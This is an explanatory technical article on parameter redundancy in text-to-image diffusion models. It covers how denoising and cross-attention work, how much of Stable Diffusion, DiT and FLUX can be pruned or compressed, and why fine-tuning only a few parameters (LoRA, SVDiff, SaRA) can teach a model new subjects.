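# Parameter redundancy in diffusion models, and how few weights it takes to change what they generate

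## What a diffusion model's weights do, and three meanings of redundancy

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used text-to-image systems, both work this way. These models have hundreds of millions to billions of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. Parameter redundancy is the observation that a model seems to have more weights than it needs. Some researchers reach this observation by deleting a large share of the weights and finding that image quality hardly drops. Others reach it by changing a tiny share and finding that one particular output, such as a painter's style, appears or disappears. Concluding that the style was stored in those weights is a much stronger claim, and it can be false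 even when the experiment worked.

### From noise to image

Training begins with a real image x₀. The training program draws Gaussian noise ε, picks a step t, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The constant ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The denoiser, written ε_θ, where θ stands for all its weights, is a network that takes x_t, the step t and an encoding y of the caption, and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖². This objective has no separate term for cats or Van Gogh. The weights come to encode information about them because it improves the prediction, and the objective does not assign that information to a particular place in the network.

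Generation runs the other way. The program draws pure noise, asks the denoiser for its guess, subtracts a portion of it, and repeats. One step, as Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues write it in *Finding NeMo* (2024), is

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, y) )

where α_t fixes the amount of noise that belongs to step t, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to t. Earlier diffusion models needed anywhere from 25 to 1,000 such steps for one picture. The same weights serve at every step, so a change to one of them acts on the same picture many times over.

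Running this process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and can expand the grid back into an image. The denoiser works only on this grid. In Stable Diffusion, which grew out of that work, an image of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers each, which is 1/48 as many numbers as the pixels contain.

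### How the prompt steers the image

A text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, one vector per token (a word or a piece of one, with padding at the end). The denoiser receives these vectors through its cross-attention layers.

Each cross-attention layer has three weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q multiplies the image's internal representation and gives one query vector for every position in the grid. The key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V multiply the token vectors and give one key and one value for every token. Stacked into tables Q, K and V, they combine as

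Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ contains one score for each pair of image position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax turns the scores at each position into positive numbers that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives the average of the value vectors weighted by those numbers. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the values determine what that effect is.

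K and V depend only on the prompt, whose token vectors stay fixed during denoising, so within a given layer only Q changes from step to step. An edit to W_V therefore changes what a word contributes at every position and every step. Hintersdorf and colleagues add that in most text-to-image models the denoiser receives guidance only through these cross-attention layers, though they wrote in 2024 and newer architectures differ. This makes cross-attention the obvious place to search for influential weights, but it also makes the results hard to interpret, because blocking the prompt's information there removes its effect wherever in the network it would have been used.

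### Where the weights sit

Stable Diffusion v1.5 is a convenient example because many studies use it or the similar v1.4. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole package at 1,066 million weights, including 859 million in the denoiser and 123 million in the text encoder. The remaining 84 million match the size of the autoencoder, the only other network in the package.

The denoiser here is a U-Net, the older of the two architectures in use. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages while giving each cell more numbers (320, then 640, then 1,280). A middle block works on the smallest grid, and the second half enlarges the grid, with shortcuts that carry detail from the first half. Most of the weights are in the second half. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) counts 510 million there, compared with 250 million in the first half and 97 million in the middle block. Most of the network's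 weights belong to convolutions, which combine neighbouring cells, and to layers that relate parts of the image to one another. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) reports that the cross-attention layers make up only about 5% of the parameters. *BK-SDM* (Kim, 2023) reports that versions 1.1 to 1.5 share one U-Net configuration, so each layer in v1.4 has an exact counterpart in v1.5, though its weights have different values.

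One per cent of the U-Net's 859,520,964 weights is still 8.6 million, so small percentages can mislead. A single neuron is much smaller. It is one output unit of a layer, computed from one row of the layer's weight matrix. The settings in ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet*, a published copy of the network, give token vectors of length 768, so a neuron in a cross-attention value layer has 768 weights, less than a millionth of the total. In studies that claim "a few weights", the number falls anywhere between these two sizes.

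### Diffusion transformers

Since 2022 many developers have replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) cut the latent grid into small square patches, turned each patch into a vector, and passed the sequence through a transformer. A 32 × 32 grid cut into 2 × 2 patches gives 256 vectors. Their model generated images from class labels, not text, and they compared several ways of feeding the label in. Cross-attention worked less well than a scheme in which the label and the time step set scaling factors that the network applies to all patches alike, so even this first design did not need cross-attention to take in the condition.

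Text-to-image transformers have gone two ways since. PixArt-α and SANA keep cross-attention, as Zarei, Basu and colleagues describe in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), while FLUX carries the prompt along in a branch of its own. The FLUX arrangement goes back to Stable Diffusion 3. For that model Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, gave text tokens and image tokens separate weight matrices and then joined the two sequences in a single attention operation:

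Q = [X_T W_Q^T ; X_I W_Q^I]

with K and V built the same way. Here X_T and X_I are the text and image vectors, the superscripts mark which of the two sets of weights applies, and the semicolon means that one table goes on top of the other. Image tokens attend to text tokens, and text tokens attend to image tokens. From the second block on, the key and value of a word therefore depend on the picture under construction as well as on the prompt, and the tidy property of the U-Net, K and V from the prompt alone, is gone. *TIDE* (2026) describes this as the design of most current state-of-the-art models, with FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among its examples.

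The newer models are also larger, and the text encoder makes up a bigger share of the parameters. One example is Ovis-Image, whose component sizes are listed in the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025).

| Component | Stable Diffusion v1.5 (U-Net) | Ovis-Image (diffusion transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 859 million (81%) | 7,370 million (74%) |
| Text encoder | 123 million (12%) | 2,570 million (26%) |
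| Autoencoder | 84 million (8%) | 80 million (1%) |

Much of the evidence on redundancy comes from models like the one in the left-hand column. It may not carry over to models like the one in the right-hand column, because the prompt enters them differently, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Removability, sufficiency, storage

The first meaning of redundancy is that weights can be removed. One can set a large share of them to zero, or cut out whole blocks, and the model still makes images of nearly the same quality. Kim, for example, removed several blocks from Stable Diffusion's U-Net and then trained the smaller network to imitate the original. When the model is retrained after the cut, as it was here, the result shows that a smaller network can do the job, but not that the deleted weights did nothing.

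Sufficiency means that changing only a few weights is enough to add, alter or suppress a particular output. For example, training little more than the key and value matrices of cross-attention can teach Stable Diffusion a new subject from a few photographs. In *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (2026), restricting a method of this kind to those matrices cut the trained parameters from 67.56 million to 18.87 million, and the score for fidelity to the new subjects barely changed (0.648 against 0.650).

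Storage is the claim that the content is held in the few weights, so that the rest of the network cannot produce it without them. This is harder to establish than sufficiency, which needs one successful change and a check on other outputs. A storage claim must hold for every input that might bring the content out, including inputs that nobody has tried.

None of the three implies the next. Suppose a hall stays bright enough after thirty of its forty ceiling bulbs are removed. We can't infer from this whether some small part controls the reading lamp in the corner. In this hall, a wall switch turns off that lamp and leaves every other light on. But the switch does not contain the light, so joining the two wires behind the switch plate lights the lamp again with the switch still off. If the lamp's bulb had been removed instead, no rewiring would light it.

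The same gaps exist in a network. It can have removability without sufficiency if little depends on the weights that can be deleted, so that altering them changes nothing, and the remaining weights work so closely together that no small group controls any single output. A control point, like the switch, is a place where a small change alters an output, whether or not the content is stored there. Hintersdorf and colleagues raise this possibility in their study of the neurons behind memorised images (training images that a model reproduces almost exactly). They write that the neurons they found in the value layers trigger the copying, and that other parts of the U-Net then carry it out. The paper's abstract nonetheless calls single neurons "responsible for memorizing particular training samples", which a reader could easily take to mean that the neurons store the images.

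In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) later tested whether pruning the weights thought to cause memorisation removes the memorised images. After pruning, the original prompts mostly stopped producing the copies, but when they searched directly for other text embeddings that would produce them, they found some. They concluded that pruning had concealed the images without removing them.

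*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found the same separation in the language model GPT-J, where locating a fact barely helped predict how well editing a given layer would change it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country in which Paris lies. To locate each fact, the researchers corrupted the subject of the sentence with noise, restored the internal representations at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited a single layer to replace the fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more at layers where restoration recovers more of the probability. At the layer normally chosen for editing, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of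 layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location measurement raised this to 94.8%.

The location method may be poor at finding storage, since it tracks information in the representations that pass through the network and not in the weights. Where the facts are stored therefore remains open. But edits also succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, with average scores above 96% of the possible maximum. When an edit works nearly everywhere, its success at one layer cannot be evidence that the fact was stored there. GPT-J is not an image model, so these numbers do not carry over to diffusion models, but studies that locate a concept in a diffusion model and then "confirm" the location by editing it are open to the same objection about what a successful edit shows.

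### Few weights and few directions

The word "few" is also ambiguous, because an edit can change many weights and still be described by few numbers. Hase and colleagues used a rank-one edit, which adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to a weight matrix. Applied to a 1,280 × 768 value matrix in Stable Diffusion, such an edit would generally change all 983,040 entries, but 1,280 + 768 = 2,048 numbers describe it completely. Its effect is also narrow, since the edited layer's output changes only to the extent that its input points along one particular direction, and the output shifts along only one direction.

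A change can also alter few weights but have high rank. Changing only the 768 entries along the diagonal of that matrix alters fewer than one weight in a thousand, but the change has rank 768, the highest possible, and affects the response to every input direction. Rewriting one neuron is small by both measures, because it changes a single row.

Studies that seem to agree may concern different kinds of redundancy. A method that trains a low-rank change (a change to many entries that a few numbers describe) and a method that zeroes a few hundred individual weights may both report that changing a tiny fraction of the parameters was enough to alter the model's behaviour. The first result shows that a simple adjustment spread across the layer can produce the behaviour. Only the second is evidence about whether particular weights matter, and neither alone shows how much storage the model needs.

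### How studies measure the effect

The usual measure of overall image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features between generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Peebles and Xie warn that small implementation details affect FID, and Esser and colleagues compute it on a different kind of feature, so FIDs from different papers are rarely comparable. Comparing FID before and after an edit within the same paper is more informative.

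Researchers measure copying with SSCD, which uses a network built to detect copies to score how similar a generated image is to a training image. Kowalczuk and colleagues count anything above 0.7 as a copy. In their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, prompts for memorised images scored 0.90 on average and ordinary training prompts scored 0.17.

Specificity is the extent to which an edit leaves all other outputs unchanged. Hase and colleagues test it on closely related facts. After editing a fact about Paris, they check that the model's answer about Marseille has not changed. Such tests matter because FID is computed over thousands of images at once, so it can barely change when a model loses one painter's style and the styles of a few similar painters are also damaged.

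## How much of the network can be removed

Pruning means setting weights to zero or cutting whole parts out of a network. Developers prune diffusion models to make them smaller and faster, and their results are the main evidence of how much can be removed. A figure such as "50% sparsity" (half of the weights set to zero) means little by itself, because the same model can tolerate a cut of a given size under one method and fail under another. Retraining can also repair otherwise severe damage.

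### Choosing individual weights

The simplest rule is magnitude pruning, which ranks the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero. (SaRA, a fine-tuning method, also picks out the smallest weights, but trains them to do something new.) Magnitude pruning needs no data, so it ignores the size of the inputs that the weights multiply. A small weight on a strong input can matter more than a large weight on a weak one.

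Second-order methods estimate the damage from a deletion directly. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is close to zero, so the damage depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Pruning for Diffusion Transformers*, trace current methods back to two such estimates. Optimal Brain Damage, from 1989, uses

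I_i ≈ ½ · h_ii · w_i²

where w_i is the weight and h_ii is the curvature of the loss along it, a diagonal entry of the Hessian matrix H. Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), from 1993, uses

I_i ≈ ½ · w_i² / (H⁻¹)_ii

The second formula allows the remaining weights to adjust after the deletion. Suppose a neuron has two inputs of equal strength with a correlation of 0.9. The second estimate is then only 0.19 times the first, because the surviving weight can compensate for most of the deleted one's effect. Either weight therefore looks dispensable as long as the other remains.

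The full Hessian of a network with billions of weights is far too large to compute. SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods from language-model research, therefore treat each layer separately and estimate the curvature from the layer's inputs. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights. Wanda leaves them alone and uses a much simpler score:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the norm of that input over a sample of data (the square root of the sum of its squared values). A weight of 0.1 whose input has norm 20 scores 2.0, and a weight of 0.8 whose input has norm 1 scores 0.8. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight before the second, and Wanda would do the reverse. To find the weights behind a single concept, researchers compare these scores between prompts with and without it, whereas general pruning uses a mixed sample.

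In a diffusion model, that sample also has to cover the denoising steps, since the same layer receives very different inputs at the start and at the end. Hu and colleagues used 128 samples from randomly chosen steps. The pruned model was worse when they took all the samples from early steps or all from late ones.

Hu and colleagues' method, DiT-Pruning, squares the weight in Wanda's score, giving |W_ij|² · ‖X_j‖₂. In the example, the scores become 0.2 and 0.64, so the larger weight ranks higher again. Ranking by this score is equivalent to ranking by |W_ij| · √‖X_j‖₂, which reduces the influence of the input and leaves the influence of the weight unchanged. Their argument that Wanda overstates the contribution of the weights therefore doesn't justify the new formula, which needs support from experiments.

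DiT-Pruning also changes how weights are grouped for ranking. It ranks them within each output channel in layers where importance varies strongly between channels, and across the whole layer elsewhere. This change matters more than squaring the weights. On DiT-XL/2, the 675-million-weight class-conditional transformer from Peebles and Xie, Wanda at 50% sparsity and 50 denoising steps gave an FID of 57.32, against 6.68 for the unpruned model. Squaring the weights in Wanda's score lowered the FID to 47.11, and adding the new grouping lowered it to 20.29. The new grouping alone gave 22.23.

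### Zeroing weights without retraining

At 20% sparsity, the choice of pruning method hardly matters. Hu and colleagues zeroed about 134 million weights of DiT-XL/2 with each of three methods, magnitude pruning, Wanda and DiT-Pruning. With 250 denoising steps, the FID was 5.33 before pruning and between 5.17 and 5.57 afterward. At 40% sparsity, it was 9.39 with magnitude pruning, 13.09 with Wanda and 6.53 with DiT-Pruning. At 50%, magnitude pruning and Wanda made the output much worse, raising the FID by 36.73 and 40.64, while DiT-Pruning raised it by only 8.53.

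They ran the same comparison on two text-to-image transformers, PixArt-Σ (612 million weights) and FLUX.1-dev (11.9 billion). The table gives the results at 50% sparsity. ImageReward is a model's prediction of how much people would like an image for a given prompt, and higher is better. The FLUX.1-dev rows are for 512 × 512 images generated from MJHQ, one of the study's two prompt sets, and the other rows are for 256 × 256 images.

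| Model and measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | DiT-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, FID | 5.33 | 42.06 | 45.97 | 13.86 |
| PixArt-Σ, FID | 70.31 | 92.70 | 89.66 | 69.79 |
| PixArt-Σ, ImageReward | 0.807 | −0.728 | −0.923 | 0.183 |
| FLUX.1-dev, FID | 48.64 | 66.03 | 61.44 | 52.42 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward | 0.899 | 0.133 | 0.684 | 0.828 |

When DiT-Pruning removes half of PixArt-Σ's weights, FID does not get worse, but ImageReward falls by more than three quarters. At 40% sparsity, FID is slightly better than before pruning (67.50), but ImageReward has already dropped to 0.635. FID does not use the prompt, so it can stay the same when a model's images remain realistic but match their prompts less well.

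FLUX.1-dev degraded less. Its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.272 to 0.271. The ImageReward result in the table is stronger evidence, because CLIP score can miss a loss of quality. On the study's other prompt set, at the lower resolution, magnitude pruning raised the CLIP score from 0.154 to 0.159 while FID and ImageReward both got worse. FLUX.1-dev is almost twenty times the size of PixArt-Σ, so it may have more weights to spare, though the two models also differ in architecture and training.

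Hu and colleagues report visible artefacts and wrong content when 70% or 80% of the weights are removed. If weights are removed individually and the network isn't retrained, the practical limit in these models is therefore around 40 to 50%, and lower with the older scores. The zeros are scattered through the matrices, so the pruned network runs faster only on software or hardware that can skip them.

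### Removing heads and channels

Removing larger units avoids that problem. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, and deleting it makes the matrices smaller. In *Diff-ES*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) deleted heads and the internal channels of the feed-forward layers. They divided the denoising process into stages, usually ten, and used an evolutionary search to shift sparsity between stages while keeping the average fixed. In each of up to 100 rounds, the search generated a few images with each candidate schedule, kept the best four schedules and altered them at random.

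With an OBS-style method that adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion, DiT-XL/2 had an FID of 3.63 at 31.25% sparsity and 4.25 at 43.75%, both better than the unpruned model's 4.49. At 50%, its FID rose to 12.86. SDXL, a text-to-image U-Net with 2.6 billion weights, became worse than its unpruned version earlier, between 20% and 30% sparsity. When the search selected for similarity to the original model's images, SDXL's FID went from 25.46 unpruned to 24.48 at 20% sparsity, 26.03 at 30%, 28.92 at 40% and 42.69 at 50%. Two other selection criteria gave nearly the same values up to 40%.

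The apparent improvement in DiT-XL/2 came from greater variety, which made up for less realism in FID, a score that combines the two. At 43.75% sparsity, precision (roughly, the share of generated images that resemble real ones) fell from 0.87 to 0.77, while recall (how much of the variety of real images the model covers) rose from 0.48 to 0.57. The sparsity figures are averages over stages, and the program loads a different set of pruned weights for each stage, so the result does not describe one network with 43.75% fewer weights. It shows that much of the network can be removed at any given step, but the removable part differs between steps.

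Adjusting the remaining weights accounts for much of the success. Liu and colleagues also removed heads and channels by their average Wanda score without adjusting the rest, which gave DiT-XL/2 an FID of 5.28 at 12.5% sparsity and 121.33 at 18.75%. The OBS-style method removed far more from the same network without worsening FID, so many of the deleted heads must have served a useful function that the other heads could take over.

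### Removing whole blocks or compressing them

A transformer block adds its result to its input, so its input still reaches the next block if it is deleted. Deleting a block that barely changes its input should therefore do little harm. Liu and colleagues tested this by dropping the blocks whose output was most similar to their input. In SDXL, they could drop 20% of the blocks without worsening FID (24.56), but dropping 30% worsened it to 29.71. In DiT-XL/2, dropping just under 18% worsened FID from 4.49 to 84.13. SDXL has 70 transformer blocks and DiT-XL/2 has 28, so each block in SDXL may contribute less to the output.

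Low-rank compression keeps every block but approximates the matrices inside it, replacing an n × m matrix W with a product BA, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into directions ordered by strength, gives the best approximation for any chosen r. FLUX, for example, uses 3,072 × 3,072 matrices with 9.4 million entries each. With r = 614, the two factors have 3.8 million entries in total, 60% fewer than the original matrix.

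In *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers*, Zavadski, Heid and colleagues (2026) compared deleting a block of FLUX.1-dev with compressing its matrices by 60%, one block at a time and without retraining. They measured how far the images moved from the original model's using CMMD, a distance between image sets that serves the same purpose as FID but is steadier on small sets. Adjusted for the number of parameters removed, the mean damage was 1.18 for deletion and 0.23 for compression, and deleting early blocks could make generation fail completely. Each spread was much larger than its mean (±3.36 for deletion and ±0.65 for compression), so a few very sensitive blocks probably account for most of the difference.

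Zavadski and colleagues then compressed the whole model to fixed sizes, again without retraining. The table shows the average loss on three benchmarks. GenEval checks for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, DPG tests long prompts, and HPSv2 estimates human preference. EcoDiff is an earlier method that removes attention heads and feed-forward neurons.

| Parameters remaining | Whole blocks deleted | EcoDiff | Low-rank compression |
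|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 28.3% | 46.0% | 6.7% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 9.9% |

Deleting whole blocks was the best method at 90%. A few blocks in FLUX.1-dev are therefore close to redundant, although Zavadski and colleagues began with the hypothesis that none are. Deleting more than those few destroys the model, while low-rank compression degrades it slowly.

Whether diffusion transformers tolerate compression better than language models may depend on the method. Zavadski and colleagues found diffusion transformers much more tolerant of low-rank compression, the same kind that made language models fail outright in earlier work. Hu and colleagues, who zeroed individual weights, found diffusion transformers more sensitive than language models. Both findings can be right because a matrix can have low rank without containing any zeros. Diffusion transformers may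 have many directions that can be removed from their weight matrices, but fewer individual weights that can be.

### How much retraining the larger cuts need

More of the network can be removed if it is retrained. Zavadski and colleagues trained the compressed FLUX.1-dev to imitate the original, block by block, on 190,000 images that the original had generated. At 68% of the original size, the average loss was 0.75% after 126 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor. After another 63 hours, the model was at 57% of its original size with a loss of 2.60%. At 39%, after further rounds, the loss was 12.50%. Ranking the blocks by sensitivity, which was done before the training, took about 175 GPU hours.

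In the same comparison, a method called PPCL removed runs of adjacent layers and then repaired the model by distillation (training it to imitate the original). At 68% of the original size, it lost 5.55%, measured only on the GenEval and DPG benchmarks. The low-rank model lost less than 1% on those two benchmarks, so keeping a simplified version of each layer worked better than removing some layers entirely.

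Merging is a compromise between the two. Chavhan, Chadwick and colleagues (2026), in *NanoFLUX*, shrank FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only four denoising steps, until it could run on a phone. At one stage, they had reduced the model to 3 billion weights, and it contained a long run of blocks whose output was very similar to their input. They averaged the weights of 15 of these blocks into one, which left 2.5 billion weights in the model. They then trained the merged model for 75 epochs (passes through the training data), which took about two days.

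Single-stream blocks use one set of weights for both text and image. After merging these blocks and retraining, the model's score on HPSv3, a human-preference score, fell from 10.74 to 10.66. Deleting blocks to reach the same size gave 9.66 when they were deleted all at once and 10.12 when they were deleted one at a time. Every method did worse on double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image. Scores there ranged from 9.41 to 9.81, and merging was no better than deleting one block at a time.

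The largest single cut came earlier and needed far more training. Chavhan and colleagues went from 12 billion weights to 5 billion by reducing the number of attention heads from 24 to 16, then trained the smaller model for 275 epochs on 40 H100 processors. They kept the first 16 heads without ranking them. The HPSv3 score fell from 11.45 to 11.04. As with Kim's smaller U-Net, the model was retrained so much that this result is not evidence that the other eight heads contributed nothing.

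Zavadski and colleagues found something similar when they varied how much they compressed each block. At 68% of the original size, the loss was 0.75% when they protected the sensitive blocks, 1.46% when they compressed all blocks equally and 1.63% when they ranked the blocks at random. The choice of method mattered more at 49%, where the losses were 4.68%, 6.23% and 9.69%. So many different sets of weights can be removed from these models, provided that the rest remain and can adjust, even though few weights are useless individually.

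The clearest exception is the adaptive normalisation layers of FLUX.1-schnell, which contain more than a quarter of the transformer's weights. These layers compute scaling factors from the time step and a summary of the prompt, but Chavhan and colleagues noticed that the factors hardly vary from prompt to prompt. They replaced the layers with a table of average factors for each time step. This cut the model from 12 billion weights to 8.7 billion and changed its HPSv3 score by 0.01, without any retraining. In the 2.5-billion-weight version, averaging over two samples worked as well as averaging over a thousand.

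These weights were redundant because the program could look up the numbers they computed. But this depends on the architecture. In DiT-XL/2, the class label enters the network through the same kind of layer, so replacing the factors with averages over many classes would remove the user's control over what the model generates.

### Rare concepts and average scores

Benchmark averages can hide losses just as FID can. The 68% version of FLUX.1-dev scored 0.645 on GenEval, compared with 0.647 for the original. But its counting score, for prompts that ask for a given number of objects, fell from 0.709 to 0.641. The score for prompts with two different objects rose from 0.768 to 0.818, which made up for much of the loss. At 57% of the original size, the GenEval average fell by about 5% and the counting score by about 20%.

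Two benchmarks can also disagree. Reducing the NanoFLUX transformer from 12 billion weights to 1.8 billion barely changed its score on One-IG, a benchmark that here covered prompt alignment, style and diversity. That score went from 43.1 to 43.2, while the GenEval score fell from 66.0 to 53.1. A developer who had used only One-IG would have concluded that five sixths of the weights could be removed without lowering quality.

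GenEval has a category for counting but not for most individual concepts. Hu and colleagues used 1,024 COCO prompts for their text-to-image models. If one of those prompts named a particular building, and the pruned model could no longer draw it, an average success rate over the prompts would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. If none of the prompts named the building, the rate would not change.

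Zavadski and colleagues saw losses of this kind in individual images. At strong compression, their models no longer accurately reproduced the Leaning Tower of Pisa, Bugs Bunny, Darth Vader or the Minions. The images were still of high quality and showed the general subject, such as a tower, but lacked the features that identify the original. Cartoon and manga styles also sometimes became more realistic. Zavadski and colleagues suggest that large models use part of their capacity to memorise specific characters and places, and that general image quality needs far fewer parameters.

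The evidence that compression makes models lose named subjects is suggestive at best. It consists of examples, with no count of how many subjects disappear or at what model size each one goes. The compressed models had also been retrained on 190,000 generated images. If few of those images showed the Minions, the retraining would have done little to preserve them and may have caused part of the loss. Retraining the uncompressed model on the same images, then testing both models on several hundred named subjects, would separate the effect of compression from that of retraining.

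Even if compression caused the loss of Bugs Bunny, the loss would not show where the network stored him. Low-rank compression changes nearly every entry of the matrices it is applied to, across dozens of blocks. A character that depends on fine detail in many of those matrices could disappear as easily as one that depends on a few weights in a single layer.

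## Why training a few parameters can add new behaviour

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, sometimes only three to five photographs. Developers can train all 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, but they often get similar results by training less than 1% as many parameters. These results show how little of a network has to change for the model to do something new, whereas pruning shows how much of it can be removed.

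### Reusing what the model has already learned

Suppose someone wants Stable Diffusion to draw her own dog. The model can already draw fur, floppy ears and dogs in many poses, but it lacks a link between a new word in the prompt and her dog's particular combination of features. Fine-tuning has to add that link and perhaps a few details of the dog's markings, which takes a much smaller change than learning to draw dogs from scratch.

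Many different sets of weights can also produce that change. A neuron in a cross-attention value layer computes a weighted sum of 768 input values, so requiring particular outputs for ten different input vectors gives ten equations with 768 unknowns. In general, adjusting any ten of the weights can satisfy all ten equations while the other 758 stay fixed. However, one set of ten may need only small adjustments, while another needs large ones that also alter the neuron's response to every other input vector.

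For a whole network, the side effects of a small change Δθ on the loss for ordinary images are roughly

L(θ + Δθ) − L(θ) ≈ gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where g is the slope of the loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures that also appears in pruning. Xiong, Cheng and Fu (2026), in *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning*, measured both terms in Stable Diffusion v1.5 for the removal of 20 million weights at a time. The curvature term was typically more than 110 times the slope term. A change therefore does little harm to existing abilities if it follows directions in which the loss barely curves, and fine-tuning needs only one such direction that also produces the new behaviour.

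Language-model researchers have tested how few directions are enough. They kept the original weights θ₀ fixed and trained a short vector z in

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix. As Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, recount, 200 trained numbers were enough for a language model called RoBERTa to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task, recognising paraphrases. Each number in z moves all the weights at once, so this is evidence about few directions, not few weights.

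### Three ways to train fewer numbers

The value matrix of a U-Net layer with 320 channels has 320 × 768 = 245,760 weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common method, leaves this matrix W alone and trains a change to it:

ΔW = BA

At rank 4, B is 320 × 4 and A is 4 × 768, so together they contain 4,352 numbers. A measures the input along four directions, and B turns those measurements into a shift of the output. After training, the developer can add BA to W, which changes almost every entry of W.

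Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SVDiff*, trained even fewer numbers. They split each matrix by singular value decomposition into W = UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal of Σ holds the strengths σ of the matrix's directions, and trained only a shift δ to those strengths:

W_δ = U · diag(max(σ + δ, 0)) · Vᵀ

The example matrix has 320 singular values, so SVDiff trains 320 numbers for that matrix. SVDiff can make an existing direction stronger or weaker, but cannot add a new one. A model that learns a new subject this way must be building it largely from what its layers already compute.

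SaRA trains selected individual weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *High-Efficient Diffusion Model Fine-tuning with Progressive Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests it with 5, 20 and 50 million trained weights. The figures in the table are for 5 million, on the assumption that the selected weights are spread evenly over the U-Net.

| Method | Numbers trained in a 320 × 768 matrix | Share | Entries that change |
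|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 245,760 | 100% | all |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 4,352 | 1.8% | practically all |
| SaRA | about 1,430 | 0.58% | about 1,430 |
| SVDiff | 320 | 0.13% | practically all |

SVDiff loses little quality by training so few parameters. Han and colleagues used it to teach Stable Diffusion single subjects from three to five photographs each. The results looked similar to those of DreamBooth, which in this comparison trained all the weights, about 2,200 times as many parameters. The researchers also taught the model two subjects at once, and in a comparison of 400 image pairs, raters preferred SVDiff to full fine-tuning 60.9% of the time.

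When editing a single photograph, LoRA tended to reproduce it less faithfully than SVDiff, and its files were two to three times as large. Han and colleagues still expect LoRA to do better when a model has a lot to learn, because a developer can raise its rank, and SVDiff has no such setting. SVDiff also uses the same directions for every subject. They suggest this is why adding together two separately trained subjects caused more interference than with full fine-tuning.

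### Which layers to train

An early answer came from *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, the 2022 paper that introduced a method called Custom Diffusion. Its authors first fine-tuned the whole network on new subjects and measured the relative change in each layer:

Δ_l = ‖θ′_l − θ_l‖ / ‖θ_l‖

Here θ_l and θ′_l are the layer's weights before and after. The cross-attention layers changed much more than the others, despite their small share of the parameters. Custom Diffusion therefore trains only their key and value matrices, plus a vector for the new word. (Other methods compute a change to these matrices directly, without training.)

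*Textual Localization* (2024) reports that fine-tuning the cross-attention layers on six subjects changed the value matrices most, but that training keys and values together gave the best scores for images with several subjects. *ConceptSplit* (2025) argues for training only the values. In its experiments, changing the keys made the attention maps noisy, so words were no longer linked to the right parts of the image.

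A large change in a layer's weights doesn't prove that the layer is the best place to train, since training other layers might also work if cross-attention stayed fixed. Han and colleagues came closer to testing this by applying SVDiff to 12 different parts of the U-Net. The table gives the size of the trained shifts for each part in kilobytes.

| Weights trained | Whole U-Net | Second half | First half | Middle block |
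|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,404 | 789 | 469 | 135 |
| Cross-attention | 194 | 106 | 70.4 | 17.7 |
| Cross-attention keys and values | 84.8 | | | |
| Two-dimensional weights (ordinary matrices) | 617 | | | |
| Four-dimensional weights (convolutions) | 355 | | | |
| One-dimensional weights | 430 | | | |

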